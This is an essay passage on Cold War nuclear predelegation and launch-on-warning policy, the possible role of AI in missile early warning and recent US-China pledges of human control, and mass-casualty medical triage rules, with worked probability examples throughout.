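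The attack also had to be of a listed kind. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), the list included missiles launched at the United States from a submarine, air attacks on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad that such forces occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States. Attacks on forces abroad counted only if the enemy evidently intended to make those forces "militarily ineffective" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2001).

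How hard a commander had to try to reach the President depended on the situation. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, explained the rules to President Lyndon Johnson in September 1964, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. Johnson had approved an updated version of them that March, understanding it to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

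| Situation | Duty to contact the President | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, for retaliation | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
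| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

These rules depend on both urgency and stakes. A commander could use nuclear weapons without calling first if waiting would let the bombers through and if the weapons would explode far from civilians. Bundy traced the second condition to Eisenhower, who thought the decision was much less serious if the weapons would hit only military forces.

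Reversibility plays a small part in the advance authority. Once the President can be reached, the commander must stop using weapons on his own authority, but strikes already made cannot be reversed. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* does require the Atlantic commander to warn the crews of retaliating aircraft that he may recall them before they reach their targets.

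### What counts as a major attack

Eisenhower worried most about attacks on forces abroad. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that on 19 December 1958 he asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. His adviser Gordon Gray answered that they covered any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas.

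The President then asked whether, if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He also said he did not want an incident like the sinking of the USS Panay, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft attacked in China in 1937, to turn into a major attack. His officials replied that the paper stated only principles and that each commander's orders would deal with such cases. The President kept the paper for further study instead of signing it.

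Eisenhower kept tightening the language. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defence, that he did not want the wording to give the commanders licence, and asked Gates to meet them in person to make sure they all understood it the same way. The order to Strategic Air Command makes each commander responsible for making sure that nobody assumes the authority "through accident or misinformation".

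Some cases remained hard to define. Lay noticed that the 1958 draft defined an attack as a major assault posing an immediate and vital threat, but one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a large American port submerged. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether, during fighting in the Middle East, the attacker might belong to a country there.

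Eisenhower had doubts about letting a conventional attack trigger the advance authority, but the provision remained. Burr points out that if Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used them first. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because a ground offensive usually takes days, so the President would probably be alive, reachable and able to decide. The general losing the battle would also be the one judging whether there was time to call him. Eisenhower reduced the danger by ruling out Soviet territory as a target unless the United States was also under attack, but the Soviet government might not have respected the distinction.

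### When silence counts as an attack

The order to Strategic Air Command allows retaliation only if a prescribed procedure has confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States and the commander cannot communicate with the Joint Chiefs. The order to the Atlantic commander appears to let a loss of communication substitute for that confirmation. He must use every available means to find out whether there has been an attack, but if he has first established that he cannot communicate with anyone in the United States, he may "assume that an attack has occurred".

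The passage comes just before the section on retaliation, which uses a procedure from the preceding section to confirm the attack. Silence may therefore have been enough to permit a nuclear strike. Gaps in the text make it impossible to be sure, and the missing pages may contain further safeguards. But the rule is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's view, quoted in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), that a commander must have known "in fact" that the attack had happened.

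Such a rule makes sense because if commanders needed confirmation from Washington, an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying Washington. The more completely a first strike succeeded, the fewer people would remain to report it. If commanders treated silence as no evidence of an attack, an enemy would therefore gain by striking the leadership.

But communication lines also fail in peacetime. On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska simultaneously lost its lines to the air defence headquarters in Colorado and to the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. Bomber crews prepared to take off. The crew of a bomber already flying near Thule then confirmed that the base was still there. The lines were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

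Some invented figures show how much the shared relay matters. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of an attack is one in 100,000, and that half of all attacks would cut every line to Washington. The commander has four lines, and each fails on one day in 100. If they fail independently, all four fail together on one day in 100 million, and the probability that silence means an attack is 99.8 percent. If they share a relay that fails on one day in 10,000, that probability is about 5 percent.

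In a crisis, if the chance of attack that day were one in 100, the same silence through the same relay would indicate a 98 percent probability of attack. Retaliating would still carry a one-in-fifty chance of starting a nuclear war because of a motor failure. The declassified passage does not distinguish between a crisis and an ordinary day.

A commander who hears nothing also cannot tell from the silence who attacked, although the orders allow retaliation only against "the enemy identified as responsible". He also has to know whom he is trying to reach. Notes from a March 1964 briefing on the instructions show power passing from the President to the Vice President and then to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Burr (2012) notes in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that there was no Vice President at the time and that, by law, the Speaker of the House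 came next.

### Britain's sealed letters and the Soviet Perimeter system

Britain also plans for an attack that destroys its government. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles, telling the captain what to do if that happens. The prime minister can reportedly order the captain to retaliate or not to retaliate, put him under an ally's command, or leave the choice to him. The letters stay sealed on board, and when the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy them unread.

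Under the 1983 procedure, a British submarine captain could also treat silence as a sign of attack. He could start opening his sealed orders after an evident nuclear attack on Britain, or after four hours without any naval communications from the country. Later accounts say that captains also check whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. But an enemy cannot easily find a submarine at sea, so its captain loses little by waiting another day. D in the threshold formula is therefore close to zero, and he should wait until he is nearly certain. The commander of a bomber on a runway cannot wait that long. Britain has made the decision less urgent by hiding the weapons. Opening the orders by mistake also need not lead to a launch, because they may tell the captain not to fire.

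The Soviet Union relied more on machines. Its Perimeter system entered service in 1985. According to Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, a senior official had to switch it on during a crisis, and it then monitored seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked its links to the General Staff. If those still worked and no further signs of attack came for some time, probably between fifteen minutes and an hour, it shut down. If the links had failed, it passed launch authority to officers in a deep bunker, who could fire small rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

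Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic the system was, and some deny that the country ever deployed a fully automatic version. In most of the more recent accounts, a human makes the final decision. If Yarynich's description is right, silence alone could not trigger Perimeter, a safeguard missing from the surviving text of the American rule. In the example with the shared relay, suppose the commander also needs a signal from a sensor that detects every real attack and gives a false reading on one day in 10,000, for reasons unrelated to the relay. The probability that the alarm is genuine then rises from 5 percent to 99.8 percent.

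Yarynich also argued that the system reduced the pressure on leaders to launch on an unconfirmed warning, because a leader who knew that others could retaliate after his death could wait to see whether the missiles were real.

### Why civilians gave up control

The main argument for advance authority is deterrence. If killing the President would paralyse the American forces, an enemy has a reason to try it in a crisis. Advance authority makes such a strike much less useful to the enemy. The threshold formula cannot capture this benefit, because retaliation does little for a country that has already lost its cities. The benefit comes from the enemy believing, before it attacks, that the United States would retaliate.

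Eisenhower's secrecy weakened the argument that advance authority deterred attack, since an enemy can only be deterred by something it knows or suspects. The air defence authority, which was the less dangerous of the two, was described in a magazine. The authority to retaliate was kept secret, and the six or seven commanders who received it had to certify that they had shown it to nobody. Soviet leaders may have assumed that such an arrangement existed, but the American documents cannot show whether they did.

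John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had other reasons for wanting the instructions kept secret. He expected them to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. His department also saw a political advantage in leaving control with the President, but Dulles did not press the point. Two of his advisers had already recommended in May 1957 that he accept advance authority for Strategic Air Command (Smith and Bowie, 1957, *Use of Nuclear Weapons*). Dulles did win a change in the instructions. The version for Europe, reproduced in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, makes the defence of American forces abroad subject to any agreements with the host country.

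The political scientist Peter Roman has asked why civilian leaders willingly gave up control over something so important and accepted the added danger. Eisenhower did so partly because he trusted his commanders and did not believe that Soviet leaders would choose to destroy their own country. In January 1961, Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. According to Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), Kennedy kept the instructions anyway because he was reluctant to overturn a major military decision by the general who had commanded the D-Day landings.

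In January 1963 McNamara feared that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the President should decide to launch. But fourteen months later he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions.

Delegation also tends to spread downwards, because a general given the authority may, like the President, be dead when it is needed. Eisenhower worried about this and did not want the authority passed to lower commanders, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. NZPA's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* reports a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, that some officers down to the rank of major had received it. The 1957 authorisation set the lower limit at commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. Ellsberg's claim may describe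 what happened in practice, but the declassified orders do not confirm it.

In October 1968 Johnson's advisers told him about the most serious flaw in the existing instructions. If he died or disappeared during an attack, commanders would launch a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country was responsible and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, by then the national security adviser. Johnson approved a more limited response against the country responsible, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack.

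That description is hard to reconcile with Bundy's 1964 summary, which allowed attacks on the Soviet Union only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States and did not mention China. Burr suggests that the 1964 instructions lacked an explicit order to spare China. Either the orders were broader than Bundy told the President, or two sets of officials understood them differently. Secrecy made such errors harder to find, since even people writing top secret studies of the command system could not discuss the instructions freely.

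### Letting software judge the conditions

Eisenhower and his officials deliberated mostly in advance. He asked for a policy statement in March 1956 and was still correcting the instructions four years later. By then his officials had argued over torpedoes, allied governments and the meaning of "major". In an emergency, a commander would mainly have had to decide whether the conditions for using the weapons were met.

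An AI system could check incoming data against such a list of conditions far faster than a general could, but it could also wrongly conclude that they had been met. A pledge to keep people in control of nuclear weapons does not remove that risk, because people made every judgement in Eisenhower's system and could have made the same mistake.

The orders permitted commanders to act but, in the passages now public, did not require them to. A general who lost contact with Washington on a quiet day could doubt that it meant war and keep telephoning. Software that acts whenever its conditions are met makes only the checks its designers thought to include, so it may need stricter conditions than a general would.

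The river authority could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it lets its software breach the levee when an upstream gauge reads above the danger mark and nobody at headquarters answers. A single storm could meet both conditions without raising the river much, by damaging the gauge so that it reads too high and bringing down the telephone line. The authority should add a second gauge with separate power and communications, and should not treat an unanswered call as evidence of a flood.

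Officials can also test for false alarms before giving the software any authority. Great floods are too rare to show how well the rule detects them, but officials can go through ten years of records and count the days on which every condition was met and nothing was wrong. On any such day, the software would have breached the levee.

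## Recallable bombers, missiles that cannot be recalled, and AI early warning

Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders settled who could use nuclear weapons without asking him. In the same years, the Air Force worked on how to react to a warning before anyone knew whether it was true. Its bombers needed hours to reach the Soviet Union and could turn back on the way, so the Air Force proposed to launch them at once and let the government check the warning while they flew. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) dates Eisenhower's approval of this system, called positive control or "fail safe", to 1958.

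### Turning back by default

General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, explained the system to the Joint Chiefs in the U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. Before take-off, officers give each crew a turning point on its route. A crew that reaches the point without hearing a "go" word flies home, so nobody has to find and recall it. One transcription of the memorandum, the U.S. Air Force's *Launching of the Strategic Air Command Alert Force* (1956), is dated 10 March 1956, but White mentions an order he gave on 1 March 1958, so the year must be 1958.

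In tests, the go word reached 95 percent of the aircraft. Because crews were to turn back without it, about one in twenty would have gone home by mistake in a real war. If crews had instead been ordered to attack unless they heard a recall, then with the same radios, one bomber in twenty would have flown on to its target after a false alarm. A war plan can still work without five of every hundred bombers, but five bombers attacking by mistake would probably start a war.

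A bomber crew that heard nothing therefore turned back, whereas under the Atlantic commander's orders silence apparently counted as evidence of an attack. Turning back by default had a weakness, because an enemy who destroyed the headquarters early enough could have stopped the bombers, unless a surviving commander had the authority to send the go word.

White expected the coming early-warning radars to pick up false targets that nobody could at first tell apart from an attack. He did not want to launch missiles on a warning because they "could not be turned back". Bombers under positive control could turn back, and he had already ordered Strategic Air Command to automatically launch its alert force (the part it kept ready for immediate take-off) in a defence emergency.

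The threshold for acting before review leads to the same rule. For bombers, C, the harm from acting on a false alarm, seems to be little more than wasted fuel and tired crews, while D, the harm from waiting, is the loss of the bombers on their runways, so almost any serious alarm justifies take-off. For missiles, C is a nuclear war. White could distinguish the two cases without knowing how accurate the radars would be, which is useful when the equipment is new and nobody has a record of its errors.

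In 1960, the National Security Council's planners also doubted that American doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on a warning alone (National Security Archive, 2019). Burr notes that they wanted a reliable network of sensors to report actual nuclear explosions on American soil.

### What a recall costs

White told the Joint Chiefs that his system would get bombers into the air "without the slightest risk" if the alarm was false. In September 1961, three weeks after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall, Carl Kaysen's White House paper *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* showed that this was too optimistic. Kaysen, a Harvard economist working for Bundy, thought that if the crisis went on for months, some Soviet action would probably look enough like an attack for the United States to launch its bombers and then discover its mistake.

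The first wave needed about six hours to reach the line at which it had to turn back. After landing, each aircraft needed about eight hours before it could take off again. If the flight home took as long as the flight out, a bomber recalled at the line would be out of action for about 14 hours after the recall. Outside the alert force, which had about a third of all bombers and missiles and nearly half the weapons, another 22 percent of the full force would also have taken off by then.

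The aircraft still on the ground would have had the wrong targets, because planners had chosen those targets on the assumption that the first wave had already hit its own. For much of a day, the United States would have had a smaller force and a plan that no longer fitted it.

Kaysen concluded that the Soviet Union could gain by faking an attack, because it could wait for the recall and strike while the bombers were refuelling. He also concluded that American leaders might refuse to accept that an alarm was false once the bombers were in the air, because a recall would leave the country weak at the worst moment. This second danger undermines positive control, which exists to give leaders time to find out whether a warning is true. The longer they take, the more they have to lose by deciding that it is false.

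The earlier a recall comes, the less it disrupts the force. By Kaysen's figures, a bomber that turned back after one hour would be ready again nine hours later instead of 14, and much less of the follow-on force would have left. Early checks are therefore the most valuable, even though the turning point seems to leave six hours for checking. Kaysen recommended that Strategic Air Command study how a false alarm would affect its plans and prepare alternative targets for the parts of the force that remained.

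Soviet radar could show American bombers approaching, but not whether they had orders to turn back. In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council about American bombers flying towards its borders. Its delegate said that meteors appeared on Soviet radar screens, as they did on American ones. If Soviet bombers also took off in response to such signals, he argued, each fleet would see the other and conclude that war had begun. The United States could recall its bombers, but it could not recall a missile that the Soviet Union had fired in response to them.

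An agency that wants to fast-track a reversible action should therefore ask what else will happen before it reverses the action. A river does not respond when staff open a gate by mistake, but a rival government that sees bombers, or a bank's customers who hear that a regulator has frozen its payments for an hour, may do something that nobody can undo.

### Missiles that leave within minutes

The first American long-range missiles ran on liquid fuel and could take up to 15 minutes to launch, while solid-fuel Minuteman missiles need only seconds. The Air Force began installing Minutemen in Montana in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Its secretary told President Kennedy that on normal alert, all twenty missiles in the first complex could launch within thirty seconds.

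This speed made launch on warning practical. Under that policy, a president fires the missiles after sensors have reported an attack but before the first warhead lands, so that the attack hits empty silos. Radar gave about 15 minutes' warning in the early 1960s, and satellites later extended this to nearly 30. RAND analysts estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. That leaves about eight minutes with radar alone, or at most 23 with satellites, for officers to assess the warning, reach the president and explain the options.

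An attack from submarines near the coast could leave even less time. A 1981 Pentagon report examined a case in which missiles struck the command system three and a half minutes after the first one broke the surface, and found that no combination of equipment and procedure was fast enough.

Supporters of launch on warning mostly valued it as a deterrent. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, wrote in 1971 that the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive. The RAND analysts also wanted the ability, but they did not think saving the missiles was important enough to require a president to launch on warning. Their position is coherent, because the threat works as long as Soviet planners cannot rule out a prompt launch, and the president can still decide to wait.

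When a warning arrives, however, either deterrence has failed or the alarm is false, and a launch has to be worth its risks at that moment. If the country waits, it may lose its silo missiles, but it could still retaliate because its submarines at sea would survive. If starting a nuclear war by mistake is a hundred times worse than losing the silo missiles, and waiting for explosions would reveal every false alarm, the president should launch only when an attack is more than 99 percent certain.

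No single sensor of the period came close to that. In 1969 a White House analyst, Lawrence Lynn, said that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, and that the new warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack in a given year was one in 1,000 (an invented figure), an alarm from that satellite alone would have had about a 0.1 percent chance of being real.

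The usual safeguard against false alarms was to require agreement between different kinds of sensor. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, a missile manufacturer, called the probability of matching false alarms from two such systems "infinitesimal". That is roughly right if the systems fail independently, but a fault in the computer that combines their reports can produce a false warning even when every sensor is working.

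### Odom's objections

On 1 October 1979 the Pentagon added an option to launch Minuteman missiles under attack to the national war plan. William Odom, an army officer on the White House national security staff, wanted it removed. In a memo to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, he argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack.

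Odom also objected to the targets. The option aimed mainly at Soviet silos, which would be empty if the Soviet Union had already fired, and at some conventional military sites. This objection weakens the case for haste more than doubts about the sensors do, because even with a perfect warning, the missiles would mostly have hit empty silos. Acting quickly would also have used up the Minutemen, and if the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the first strike could destroy many of the warheads arriving in the second.

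Odom's memo probably never went beyond Brzezinski. A few weeks later, on 9 November 1979, the air defence command's screens showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded an exercise tape into a warning computer. Burr describes a night-time call in which Brzezinski heard that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Carter would have had perhaps three to seven minutes to decide. Just before Brzezinski rang him, he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. Burr dates the call to 1980, so his account may combine two false alarms.

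Both sides can cite the episode. As Odom feared, an error in one computer produced a convincing false warning of an attack, but independent sensors exposed it within minutes. Because they did so before President Carter had to choose, the episode does not show what he would have done with a few minutes left and the sensors still in disagreement. A 1978 Pentagon study of that situation concluded that a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate but, as a matter of policy, should not have to.

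Some officials refused to accept the choice. Robert McNamara reportedly told a general in the early 1960s that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defence secretary, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles for enough to survive. He rejected a costly warning satellite partly because stronger silos made early warning less important.

Ronald Reagan's directive on nuclear planning, NSDD 13, came close to White's rule. It said the United States should not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but should be ready to launch its recallable bombers as soon as it had warning of a nuclear attack. It did not forbid launching missiles under attack, because the government wanted to keep Soviet planners uncertain. George W. Bush criticised the prompt-launch posture as a candidate, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither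 ended the posture.

### Whether AI would give leaders more time

Supporters of AI in early warning want software to combine and interpret the sensor data in seconds, so that leaders can spend more of this window thinking. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI might also make warnings more accurate. Software could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, or compare its heat signature with those of known missiles. It could also look for odd patterns in the readings that suggest a broken sensor, which matters because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

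Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, reply that checking the software's output may take as much time as the software saves, or more. They give three reasons to expect a slow check. Test results show how often a system is right, but not whether a particular warning is right, and even a rare false alarm could start a nuclear war. Machine-learning systems can make mistakes that no human observer would make. Their reasoning is often opaque, so a leader who wants to know why the software reports an attack may have to wait for an answer.

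Even if AI makes early warning much more accurate, most alarms could still be false because attacks are so rare. Suppose AI reduces false alarms from one a year to one a century, and the chance of attack remains one in 1,000 a year. Ten of every eleven alarms would still be false, so leaders would have to check each one. Supporters of AI early warning could still point to a real benefit, since leaders would receive 99% fewer false alarms. But an official who has never seen a false alarm may find it harder to believe that an alarm is false.

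Whether leaders gain time depends on how long the check takes. If analysts now need six minutes to assess a warning and software does it in ten seconds, a four-minute check gives the president almost two extra minutes, and an eight-minute check takes away about two. Amoroso and colleagues argue from known weaknesses of AI rather than timed trials, so they are right to conclude only that the check may cancel the gain, but supporters of AI early warning still have to show that it won't.

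Some checks do not require anyone to understand the software. In Burr's account, the officers who cleared the false alarm compared it with other warning systems' readings. A government could run the same comparison outside the AI system and in parallel with it. This would address much of the worry about opacity, but it would help less against an enemy who knows how to fool several sensors at once, and Kaysen's feint gives an enemy a reason to try.

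Better detection also cannot show why a rocket was launched. Agahi points out that judging this takes political and military context that the software may lack. In January 1995, Russian radar crews correctly detected a rocket rising off Norway. It carried scientific instruments, and Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Software that correctly identified the object as a rocket would have reported it too, so a current list of announced launches would have helped more than better detection.

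The need to decide on nuclear retaliation before a missile lands comes largely from the policy of launching before impact. Amoroso and colleagues call the time pressure in nuclear warning inherent because a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, but only the flight time is inherent. A government that relies on submarines for retaliation, as Britain does, can wait until warheads explode before deciding. It would still want a fast warning so that it could get bombers off their runways, move its leader somewhere safer, and call the other capital.

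Those steps are the best use of AI warnings. Taking them on a false alarm would do harm, as Kaysen showed for the bombers, but they could be reversed. The software could also quickly flag a doubtful sensor, giving leaders a reason to wait. If it wrongly cast doubt on a real attack, the country might lose its silo missiles, but it would keep its submarines. A faster recommendation to launch missiles would help little.

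Most of this is still a debate about proposals. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (June 2026) revisited their 2024 article, which found both opportunities and risks in nuclear uses of AI. They now judge that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though it has continued some nuclear applications, such as protecting command networks against cyberattack.

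AI for early warning may be becoming a higher priority. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other data and identify missile threats. Such a system could affect a nuclear decision even if no official had decided to give AI a role in one.

### Pledges of human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words (quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*). According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to hand AI that control and called the principle a good place to start. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment,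 consider it a valuable first step but say much work remains.

The pledge rules out a machine that launches on its own, but it does not cover the warning, the list of options given to the president or the time allowed for choosing among them. If Carter had ordered a launch because of an exercise tape, a human would still have been in control of the decision. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls the principle of a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to it.

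The two governments made further written commitments in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they would hold talks by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The official texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, and both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. In a nuclear false alarm, such a channel would help only if someone could answer within minutes and the other side believed the answer.

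Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

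The difference matters for weapons that states already use. A ship's gun in automatic mode fires at missiles without a person deciding when, which the broad version would seem to forbid and the narrow one would allow. A nuclear strike is a major operation on any reading, so both versions should cover it, although Bessent did not name nuclear weapons in the remarks that Reuters quotes. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" of 2024, because it describes even an officer who has a few seconds to confirm a computer's recommendation.

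China's published account is more general. In Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report from the state news agency, Xi says, without mentioning military decisions, that the two countries should prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement on military AI would work.

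An understanding without published details may still influence what generals ask for, and governments sometimes prefer to start with one. But until the two governments spell it out, officials cannot train to follow it, and neither side can easily show that the other has broken it. Kimball proposes a formal commitment by the main nuclear powers and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants these powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which is the only one of his proposals that would give a president more time to decide.

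## Medical triage

Triage means deciding whom to treat first when there are too few staff or machines to treat everyone at once. Doctors debate the rules and publish them beforehand, so a paramedic at a train crash only has to check a few signs and attach a coloured tag. Hospitals and ambulance crews apply such rules every day and can count their mistakes, whereas the debate over launching nuclear weapons on a warning relies on a handful of false alarms, because no government has ever done so.

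### Sorting a patient in under a minute

Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment (START), which dates from the 1980s, is among the most widely used triage rules for accidents and attacks with many casualties. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022) explains that START's checks look for impaired breathing, severe bleeding and head injury, which can kill within an hour. A green tag means a minor injury, yellow means treatment can wait, red means treatment is needed immediately, and black means the person is dead or beyond help.

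In an invented example, a woman lies near a bombed bus with a broken leg. A paramedic tells everyone who can walk to go to the far side of the road, and gives green tags to those who do. She can't walk, so the paramedic checks her breathing. If she were not breathing, the paramedic would open her airway, then tag her red if she started to breathe and black if she did not. She is taking 24 breaths a minute, and START calls for a red tag only above 30. The paramedic then presses her fingernail until it turns pale and lets go. The colour returns within two seconds, so blood is reaching her hand. A slower return would suggest shock and mean a red tag. Finally, the paramedic asks her to squeeze a hand. She does, so she gets a yellow tag, less than a minute after the paramedic reached her.

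Nobody has diagnosed the patient yet. Twenty minutes later, a nurse at a second triage point counts 34 breaths a minute, which may be a sign of internal bleeding. The nurse changes the patient's tag to red and puts her in the next ambulance.

Even people without medical training sort patients better with such a rule than without one. In an Italian trial included in Wisnesky and colleagues' review, 400 such volunteers sorted patients described on paper, some after a last-minute lesson in START. Those who had the lesson chose the right category 94 percent of the time, and the others 60 percent. By the trial's count, the trained volunteers' mistakes would have caused 91 preventable deaths and the untrained volunteers' mistakes 458.

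Casualties are harder to sort in real emergencies than in written exercises. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* (Bazyar, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2022) cites a Californian train crash after which only 45 percent of 148 people had the right START category. Of the rest, 79 were placed too high and three too low. Across studies, the review reports a pooled accuracy of 73 percent, with 14 percent of patients placed too high and 10 percent too low.

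### Five levels in the emergency department

Hospital triage nurses have a few minutes per patient instead of one, so they can use a more detailed rule. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the nurse asks, in order, whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention now; whether the situation is high-risk; how many kinds of resource, such as blood tests or scans, the patient will need; and whether any vital signs are outside the safe range.

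| Level | Patient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention immediately | Not breathing |
| 2 | Likely to get worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress | Chest pain that suggests a heart attack |
| 3 | Stable, needs two or more kinds of resource | Needs a blood test and an X-ray |
| 4 | Stable, needs one kind of resource | A cut that needs stitches |
| 5 | Stable, needs none | Wants a repeat prescription |

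The question about vital signs can move a patient to a more urgent level. The nurse reconsiders the level if an adult takes more than 20 breaths a minute or has a heart rate above 100. The woman from the bus, at 24 breaths a minute, would have prompted this review, although she passed START's breathing check. A paramedic who stopped to reconsider everyone breathing that fast would not reach the last casualties in time.

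Unlike the triage scales used in Australia, Canada and Britain, the index sets no target for how long patients at each level may wait. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that it is common and dangerous for colleagues to press the nurse to choose a less urgent level because the department is full. A level 2 patient remains level 2 even if crowding means they may have to wait. Any public body that scores cases by urgency likewise needs to keep the scores separate from its capacity to handle them. If officials lower the scores when they are short of staff, their records will show fewer urgent cases just when they are failing to handle them.

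### Tags that staff can change

Fast triage is acceptable mainly because a category only sets the patient's place in a queue, and staff expect to revise it. Nurses using the index can change a level whenever the patient's condition changes, until a doctor takes over. After a disaster, staff sort casualties again before transport and on arrival at the hospital. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* (Shaltout, Elbadri and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review in which re-sorting in hospital corrected a significant share of the errors made in the field.

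A nurse can change a triage category in a second, but cannot reverse the delay in treatment it has already caused. The category is therefore safe only if someone reassesses the patient before they can get much worse.

Triage rules also lean towards false alarms. Doctors call a false alarm over-triage, meaning a patient was put in too urgent a category, and a missed threat under-triage. American trauma systems commonly aim to under-triage no more than about 5 percent of severely injured patients, and accept that 25 to 35 percent of those they treat as severe will not be. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, gives a higher figure of 50 percent over-triage to bring dangerous under-triage down to zero. This trade-off is sensible in ordinary times, when a false alarm wastes some money and a few hours of a surgeon's time, while a miss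 can kill a patient.

Eliminating the last few missed urgent cases can increase false alarms. Khorram-Manesh, Carlström and colleagues (2023), in *The implication of a translational triage tool in mass casualty incidents*, asked doctors, nurses and paramedics in eight countries to sort the same five patient cards twice, first with their usual rule and later with a new one. Among those who normally used the Sieve rule, the share of red (most urgent) patients missed fell from about 2 percent to zero with the new rule, but the share of red labels that were wrong rose from 29 to 49 percent.

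### When false alarms cost lives

Frykberg, a trauma surgeon, suspected that this trade-off fails after a bombing, when large numbers of lightly injured people reach the hospital first. He compiled figures from ten attacks, or groups of attacks, between 1969 and 1995. In his table, over-triage is the share of survivors sent for immediate care who were not critically injured.

| Attack | Critically injured survivors | Over-triage | Deaths among the critically injured |
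|---|---|---|---|
| Guildford | 22 | 8% | 0 |
| Craigavon | 113 | 20% | 5 (4%) |
| Oklahoma City | 52 | 37% | 5 (10%) |
| Tower of London | 10 | 47% | 1 (10%) |
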